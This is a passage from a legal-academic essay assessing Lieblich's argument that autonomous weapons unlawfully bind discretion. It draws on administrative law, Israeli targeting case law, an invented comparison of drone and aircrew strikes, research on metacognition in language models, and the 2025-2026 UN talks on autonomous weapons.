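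The law's permissiveness would give Lieblich a better argument. Under the 1966 Act the Board of Trade "may" pay a grant, and under the law of armed conflict a commander may attack enemy soldiers but does not have to. A standing order to kill every enemy soldier in a sector, whatever happens, turns "may" into "must", which is what English courts object to. This argument applies however dangerous a particular soldier is, but it assumes that the state owes him something. It is also open to Viscount Dilhorne's doubt, because if a commander has good reason to destroy an enemy brigade, considering its members one by one could seem as pointless as reading applications that are bound to fail.

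Lieblich's remaining support comes from a dispute over capture. In 2009 the Red Cross published guidance under which armed forces should not kill a person they can safely capture. W. Hays Parks, a former lawyer for the US Department of Defense, called that part of the guidance legally incorrect. In 2013 Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, argued that existing law sometimes requires armed forces to capture enemy soldiers too, and Michael Schmitt disagreed. As Shany and Shereshevsky explain, the Red Cross had no explicit rule to rely on and derived the duty from the general principles of humanity and military necessity. Important states and commentators largely rejected the result. Lieblich also derives a new duty from a general principle, so his account risks the same response.

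Lieblich describes the challenges to status-based targeting as "perhaps" still *de lege ferenda*, proposals about what the law should become, and says only that they will strengthen his case if they gain support. He adds that battlefields without civilians are now rare, and that in a war against an armed group it takes discretion to establish that someone is a fighter. This is a fair point about most current wars, but it protects only civilians whom an attacker might mistake for fighters.

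### Review by courts and by armies

The best evidence that individual review is possible in war comes from Israel. In December 2006 its Supreme Court ruled on the army's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. Aharon Barak, who had just retired as the Court's president and wrote the main opinion, refused to declare the policy lawful or unlawful as a whole. He held that the answer depended on each case and set four conditions:

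- The army must have well-founded information about the person's identity and activities.
- It may not kill him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, without too much danger to its soldiers.
- Harm to bystanders must be proportionate.
- An independent investigation must follow the attack.

Barak derived the preference for arrest from the principle of proportionality in Israel's domestic law. The Court thus applied a standard of domestic public law to the use of force against non-citizens, which is roughly what Lieblich recommends.

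The circumstances made it easier to consider people individually, however. The army was pursuing particular people about whom it had gathered intelligence, often in territory it occupied, where Barak thought arrest most practicable. He classed them as civilians who took a direct part in hostilities, so the judgment did not decide what an army owes to enemy soldiers. It shows that a state can consider people individually when it is pursuing particular people, but a platoon under fire has no such intelligence about the soldiers it is fighting.

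A court willing to hear such cases also affects decisions that never reach it. In Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel*, Nottingham legal scholar Or Bassok explains that military lawyers can stop an order by warning that it "will not hold in court". Few foreigners elsewhere have this protection. In 2017 an American appeals court refused to hear a claim over the deaths of two Yemeni men in an alleged US drone strike because it considered the strike a political question. The European Court of Human Rights can hear claims only against its member states, and it has been reluctant to review their combat abroad.

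That leaves armies to supervise themselves. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, recommends "administrative accountability", meaning internal inquiries, disciplinary measures and changes of procedure. These do not always require proof of criminal intent, and she thinks they can create a group of officials who take the rules seriously. She concedes that they depend on the bureaucracy's willingness to use them.

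Lieblich's duty would be unusually hard to enforce in this way. Inquiries normally begin because something seems to have gone wrong. If a strike kills only a lawful target, there may be no sign that the attacker failed to consider him, and nobody with a reason to ask. The ordinary remedy in administrative law, a fresh decision, also cannot help someone who has already been killed. An inquiry or a court could only improve the procedure for future strikes, as the Israeli conditions did.

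### Orders and emotion

In *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, Bassok (2020) doubts that soldiers have such a duty at all. He argues that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand what an order is. He relies on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an order is an "exclusionary reason", a reason to set other reasons aside. If a friend advises you to leave at dawn, you weigh the advice against your wish to sleep. If a sergeant orders you to leave at dawn, the order is meant to stop you from weighing that wish. In Bassok's view, a soldier who could re-examine the merits of an order by the standards of administrative law would not have received an order at all.

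Criminal law reflects this. In many countries a soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless the order was manifestly unlawful. Bassok concludes that soldiers already resemble autonomous weapons in terms of discretion, but differ from them in having emotions.

In *Missing in Action*, Bassok (2016) distinguishes two tests of manifest unlawfulness. The first requires a soldier to refuse an order that is obviously illegal, and the second requires him to refuse one that revolts him. For example, if a major tells his driver to exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour to be on time for a routine activity, the order is obviously illegal but would not revolt anyone.

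The opposite case is an Israeli practice called the "early warning procedure", in which soldiers asked Palestinian residents to approach a wanted neighbour's house and tell him to come out. Military lawyers had approved the procedure, and the army used it hundreds of times before the Supreme Court ruled it illegal in 2005. A soldier who reasoned from the law as his superiors explained it would have obeyed, but Bassok thinks one who trusted his feelings might have refused to endanger the resident. He argues that if discretion were the only difference between soldiers and machines, that difference would disappear once lawyers had cleared every order by administrative-law standards, but soldiers would still be capable of disgust.

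The debate over an Israeli air strike in Gaza suggests that he is right about how some air forces work. On 9 May 2023, Israel bombed the homes of three senior members of Islamic Jihad, killing them and ten civilians, including three children. Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's security service, thought the order was manifestly unlawful. Ran Goren, a former deputy commander of the air force, replied that aircrews should not be required to examine every mission for manifest illegality. He said that crews rely on the chain of command and its lawyers, and that a pilot's conscience would alert him to a truly criminal order without his having to look for one.

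Lieblich and Benvenisti do not seem to have answered Bassok in print, but the duty to suspend attacks provides part of an answer. Raz allowed that an exclusionary reason may exclude only some considerations. A crew with orders to bomb a bridge may not reconsider whether the bridge is worth destroying. But if a crowded bus drives onto it, the crew may have to suspend the attack, and the order cannot remove that duty, because the law that imposes it also binds the commander. Someone must notice the bus and judge whether the harm has become excessive, but they need not feel disgust to do this, and disgust may not help.

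The criminal defence is not enough to support Bassok's argument, because it determines only whether a soldier is guilty of a crime. Courts set aside the decision of an official who binds his discretion, even though he usually commits no crime. Bassok accepts that the duty to obey and the defence are conceptually distinct, but thinks the difference matters little to a soldier facing an order. It matters more to the state, which owes the duty Lieblich describes.

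Armies also differ in how much an order excludes. Grimal and Pollard write in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that American soldiers may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, whereas in Germany an order must also be compatible with human dignity and serve a purpose of the service.

Bassok observes that soldiers increasingly kill from a distance, without seeing the battlefield with their own eyes, and he wonders whether the idea of an order that "pierces the eye" has become obsolete. This is awkward for his own account, because if revulsion at the sight of the victims separates soldiers from machines, a crew that bombs coordinates cleared by lawyers is already close to being a machine.

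His objection does succeed against the most demanding version of Lieblich's duty. Lieblich gives discretion to subordinates as well as commanders until the last moment, and no army could function if every gunner reconsidered the whole decision to attack. The state could instead meet its duty by having the commander consider whether to attack and the crew watch for changes that would make the attack unlawful. The person who fires would then need the ability to stop, but not the full discretion of an official.

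## Third step: judging an autonomous weapon and comparing the usual legal review

Lieblich's test and the usual legal review can reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, as an invented example shows. An army is fighting an armed group in a town. Human aircrews make 100 strikes on people they take to be fighters. Each strike kills one person, and 10 of the dead are civilians hit by mistake. The army then sends in autonomous drones, which search the town for hours and fire without human approval. They also make 100 strikes, each killing one person, but 4 of the dead are civilians, six fewer than with the crews.

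A lawyer doing the usual review starts before the drones first fly. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and one of the main questions is whether an army can aim it at a specific military target. Drones that are right 96 times out of 100 are hard to fault if human crews are right 90 times. Once the drones are in use, the lawyer asks whether the expected civilian harm, which is now lower, is excessive in relation to the advantage of killing fighters. The lawyer also looks at precautions, for which good average accuracy is not enough. If the drones' four victims were all farmers carrying long tools, the army knows of a fault and has to deal with it before the next flight.

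A lawyer conducting the review could even conclude that the army must use the drones. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to choose means that avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. If the drones are available and just as effective, sending the crews instead causes six avoidable deaths. Lieblich interprets Article 57(1) as prohibiting the drones, which would conflict with what Article 57(2) seems to require.

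Schmitt and Thurnher, who disputed the call for a ban, are content with the usual review. They think existing rules already prohibit autonomous weapons wherever the weapons would strike indiscriminately, and see no reason to prohibit them elsewhere.

Lieblich asks whether anyone considered each person at the time of the attack. The crews did, if they were doing their job, even in the ten cases they got wrong. Nobody considered any of the people the drones killed, so he would reject all 100 of their strikes, including the 96 on fighters. He is less sure that the army owes consideration to fighters, but his objection still holds because the drones have to sort through the town's civilians to find fighters, and the army owes consideration to each civilian.

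### Programmers, commanders and hard cases

Schmitt and Thurnher would answer that people did use discretion, first when they programmed the drones and again when a commander sent the drones to this town. Lieblich replies that the programmers decided too early. They may have thought hard about how to recognise a fighter, but they did so perhaps years before the attack, and he wants discretion in real time. The House of Lords accepted the £25 rule in *British Oxygen* because officials still read what applicants sent them. Once an autonomous drone is in the air, no person considers the individual case. Lieblich's reply depends on the claim that the law of armed conflict requires consideration in real time, which rests mostly on the duty to call off attacks.

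Lieblich argues that if the commander cannot foresee how the drones will behave, she has not really decided on their strikes, and people's tendency to trust computers makes this worse. If she can foresee exactly how they will behave, they are too simple to apply rules as complex as distinction and proportionality. If she can adjust them significantly until the last minute, they may not be autonomous at all.

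Most commanders would be somewhere in between. A commander who has seen the drones tested, confines them to three streets and recalls them after an hour knows roughly what they will do. States have considered a rule along these lines. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), sent to the states negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), supports a draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit. That rule would not require the commander to predict each choice the drones make. She cannot predict each choice soldiers make either, such as which doors a platoon will open when she sends it into the town. Lieblich can answer that the soldiers have discretion of their own, but then his objection is to the machine's lack of discretion, and the commander's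 lack of foresight adds little to it.

The army could also program the drones to hold their fire in situations they cannot resolve. Lieblich objects that recognising a situation as complex is itself a substantive decision, which takes discretion. The objection has some force. If the drones fire only above a certain confidence level, they killed the four civilians because they misjudged the situation with confidence above that level. A stricter threshold might have saved some of the civilians, but perhaps not all. Still, a human crew that mistakes a farmer for a fighter has also failed to notice that the case is hard, and an imperfect rule about holding fire can save lives.

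He is similarly doubtful about a machine that rescues people from dangerous places and carries a weapon to protect itself. Letting it kill merely to preserve itself would amount to allowing killing in defence of property. Shooting an attacker might be justified if destroying the machine would also kill the person it is rescuing. But someone has to establish that this is the situation, which Lieblich thinks takes considerable discretion outside textbook cases.

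### Bullets, torpedoes and landmines

Lieblich argues that a ban on bound discretion would not make rifles unlawful, even though nobody can call back a bullet. The time between decision and impact is negligible for bullets, artillery rounds and ballistic rockets, so a change that calls for a new decision is highly unlikely before they hit. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, would probably operate for long periods. In the ICRC's example of such a change, an army uses a civilian bus to carry troops, but the bus returns to purely civilian use before the strike.

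However, elapsed time is a matter of degree, and some accepted weapons take a long time to reach their targets. A homing torpedo, one of Heller's examples, needs 15 minutes to travel ten nautical miles at 40 knots, and it may find the ship by itself from the noise of the propellers. A cruise missile needs more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres. Lieblich could say that a weapon that travels for a long time must have some way to abort the attack, and some do. Otherwise he would have to accept that navies have been breaking the law by using homing torpedoes since the Second World War.

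Heller's other example, area fire, is harder for Lieblich to answer because it has little to do with time. Artillery crews sometimes shell a wood or a crossroads to keep the enemy out, without knowing who is there. The shells land quickly, but nobody ever considers the people there as individuals. If such fire can be lawful, the duty can at most require someone to consider each attack, not each person who may die in it. But a commander who sends an autonomous drone into the same wood for ten minutes to look for tanks has considered that attack about as well as the artillery officer did hers.

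Lieblich also says that simple weapons do not "presume to exercise discretion", because they only follow physical rules. This distinguishes shells from drones better than elapsed time does, but it also groups the homing torpedo with the drones. He does not explain why it should matter to the person hit whether a weapon presumes to exercise discretion.

Lieblich largely accepts the comparison between autonomous weapons and landmines, which can wait for years. He suggests that mines may be indiscriminate because they bind discretion. He adds that a reasonable commander knows that a mine is dumb and will restrict its use, but will be tempted to rely on a sophisticated weapon's "chimera of discretion" in place of her own. His argument is plausible, but the law on mines gives it little support. States banned anti-personnel mines by a separate treaty in 1997, which would have been largely unnecessary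 if the general law already prohibited weapons that bind discretion. The treaty binds only its parties, several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it, and mines against vehicles remain lawful in principle.

### Machines that check their own judgement

Lieblich wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons bind discretion because they run on predetermined algorithms and cannot engage in human-like metacognition. This is less true now, because a modern AI model learns from examples and may respond to a new situation in a way no programmer chose. Lieblich noted that a rigidly programmed weapon can still be unpredictable, but he thought of the programming itself as fixed patterns that could not adjust.

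By 2025, researchers were finding limited forms of metacognition in language models. In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers had begun to re-evaluate its first approach to a problem, though nobody had taught it to. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman (2025) let models choose between answering a question and passing it to a partner. He found that recent models made some use of their own confidence, but the ability was coarse and depended on context. Jack Lindsey (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested something closer to introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model he tested detected and named the concept about one time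 in five.

Ackerman's experiment resembles a drone's choice between firing and referring the case to a human, so it bears directly on Lieblich's argument about hard cases. The word "cannot" in the argument's premise now looks too strong. The premise may still hold for many actual weapons, since a small drone that sorts images into "tank" and "not a tank" has little in common with a large language model.

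It is also unclear how much metacognition Lieblich would require of a machine. If it only has to notice its own uncertainty and change its mind, his objection will weaken as machines improve. If it must do this in the way a human does, it is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether it does. Lieblich does not rely on a rule of administrative law that would support a more durable objection. When legislation gives a power to a particular authority, that authority generally may not hand it to someone else, however capable.

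### Six deaths and twenty strikes that never happened

Lieblich criticises the defenders of dignity because they have to prefer more deaths caused by people to fewer caused by machines, but he seems to be in the same position in the invented town.

Lieblich could dispute the numbers and expect the drones' advantage to disappear as the armed group changed its clothes and tactics. That may be right, and an army could find out by counting the civilians killed. But suppose that after 10,000 strikes each, the crews had killed 1,000 civilians and the drones 400. Lieblich would then have only the argument from respect, and the difference would be 600 deaths instead of six.

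Trusteeship makes his position harder to defend. If asked in advance, a woman who lives in the town would probably choose the weapon less likely to kill her. A state that must take her interests into account would struggle to explain choosing the other one.

Heller trusts human judgement in combat much less than Lieblich does. He would let the army use the drones, though he would not expect such results in a dense town any time soon.

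Shany and Shereshevsky draw attention to the strikes that did not happen, which the example has so far left out. Suppose the crews had 120 opportunities to strike that they thought lawful but held their fire in 20 of them, for reasons such as a fighter looking about sixteen or burying a friend. Drones programmed to use all the force the law allows would fire 120 times. At the same error rate as before, they would kill about 5 civilians and 115 fighters, while the crews killed 10 civilians and 90 fighters. The drones would still kill fewer civilians, but they would kill 20 more people in total. The usual review gives no weight to those extra deaths, because the law permits killing fighters.

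Programmers could set the drones to spare more people than the law requires, which would address the concern about how many people are killed. But it would not give anyone a choice at the time of the attack, which is what matters to Shany and Shereshevsky.

Shany and Shereshevsky also suggest a way around the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on arbitrary killing. They think human rights law might take priority on humanitarian concerns that nobody anticipated when states codified the law of armed conflict, such as the loss of human control. If courts agreed, a killing without discretion could be arbitrary even where the law of armed conflict permitted it. But they present this as a way the law could develop, and no court has yet adopted it for autonomous weapons.

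### Systems that recommend targets

The army could also let the drones find targets and have a person approve each strike. If this led to four errors or fewer, Lieblich would not have to justify any extra deaths. He would have to do so only if human approval made the results worse, for example because officers often overruled the machine when it was right.

An officer's signature alone would not satisfy Lieblich. Shany and Shereshevsky report the criticism that people defer too much to machine-generated recommendations, so human control is only nominal. On Lieblich's test, an officer who approves every name on a list has bound his discretion as much as a licensing officer who withdraws licences without reading the files.

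The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described such a practice in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. His sources told him that officers in the Gaza war often spent about 20 seconds on a target recommended by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine targets independently. If Abraham's sources were right, those strikes fail Lieblich's test even though a human approved each one. Lieblich's argument therefore applies well beyond autonomous weapons, and a rule that only required a person to be involved in the decision would not satisfy it.

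Lieblich does not say how much time or information the officer needs. Lord Reid's standard suggests that, at a minimum, the officer must be able and willing to reject a recommendation because of something the system did not take into account. Twenty seconds might be enough time to judge a strike on a tank in a field, but probably not one on a man in an apartment block.

### Human control in the treaty talks

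Supporters of regulation often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons. Lieblich thinks the phrase explains little by itself and would interpret it to mean that humans make the final targeting decision whenever human lives are affected.

The states negotiating in Geneva have considered a looser requirement. Their expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the purpose was to ensure that the weapons comply with the law of armed conflict. If so, human control is a means to lawful results, and an army whose drones complied better without it could question the need for it. Lieblich's duty would still apply to that army. The wording changed again at the group's last session, where Greece preferred the original text but could accept "control and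 human judgment", according to a UN transcript.

The ICRC wanted the group to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It supports the ban mainly because it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful harm to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ban would keep the drones out of the invented town without relying on a theory of war as government. However, it would not protect a tank's crew, to whom Lieblich tentatively extends the duty he proposes.

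The experts' report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator (Aurel Sari, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Sari notes that "capable" could cover sensors and analytical software that only sometimes contribute to a strike. States might then have to review such software under Article 36, including some systems that recommend targets, even if a human normally approves their suggestions.

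Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*, relays an account, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours of the talks. They reportedly removed safeguards for human review and a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, regretted that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

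Those negotiations did not follow. The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations, but the conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by an advocacy group that favours a treaty, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the final night. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the draft contained neither.

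Lieblich claims to interpret duties that already bind states, so his argument does not need a new treaty. The United States also maintains that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons, as Shany and Shereshevsky note, but it does not conclude from this that the weapons are unlawful.
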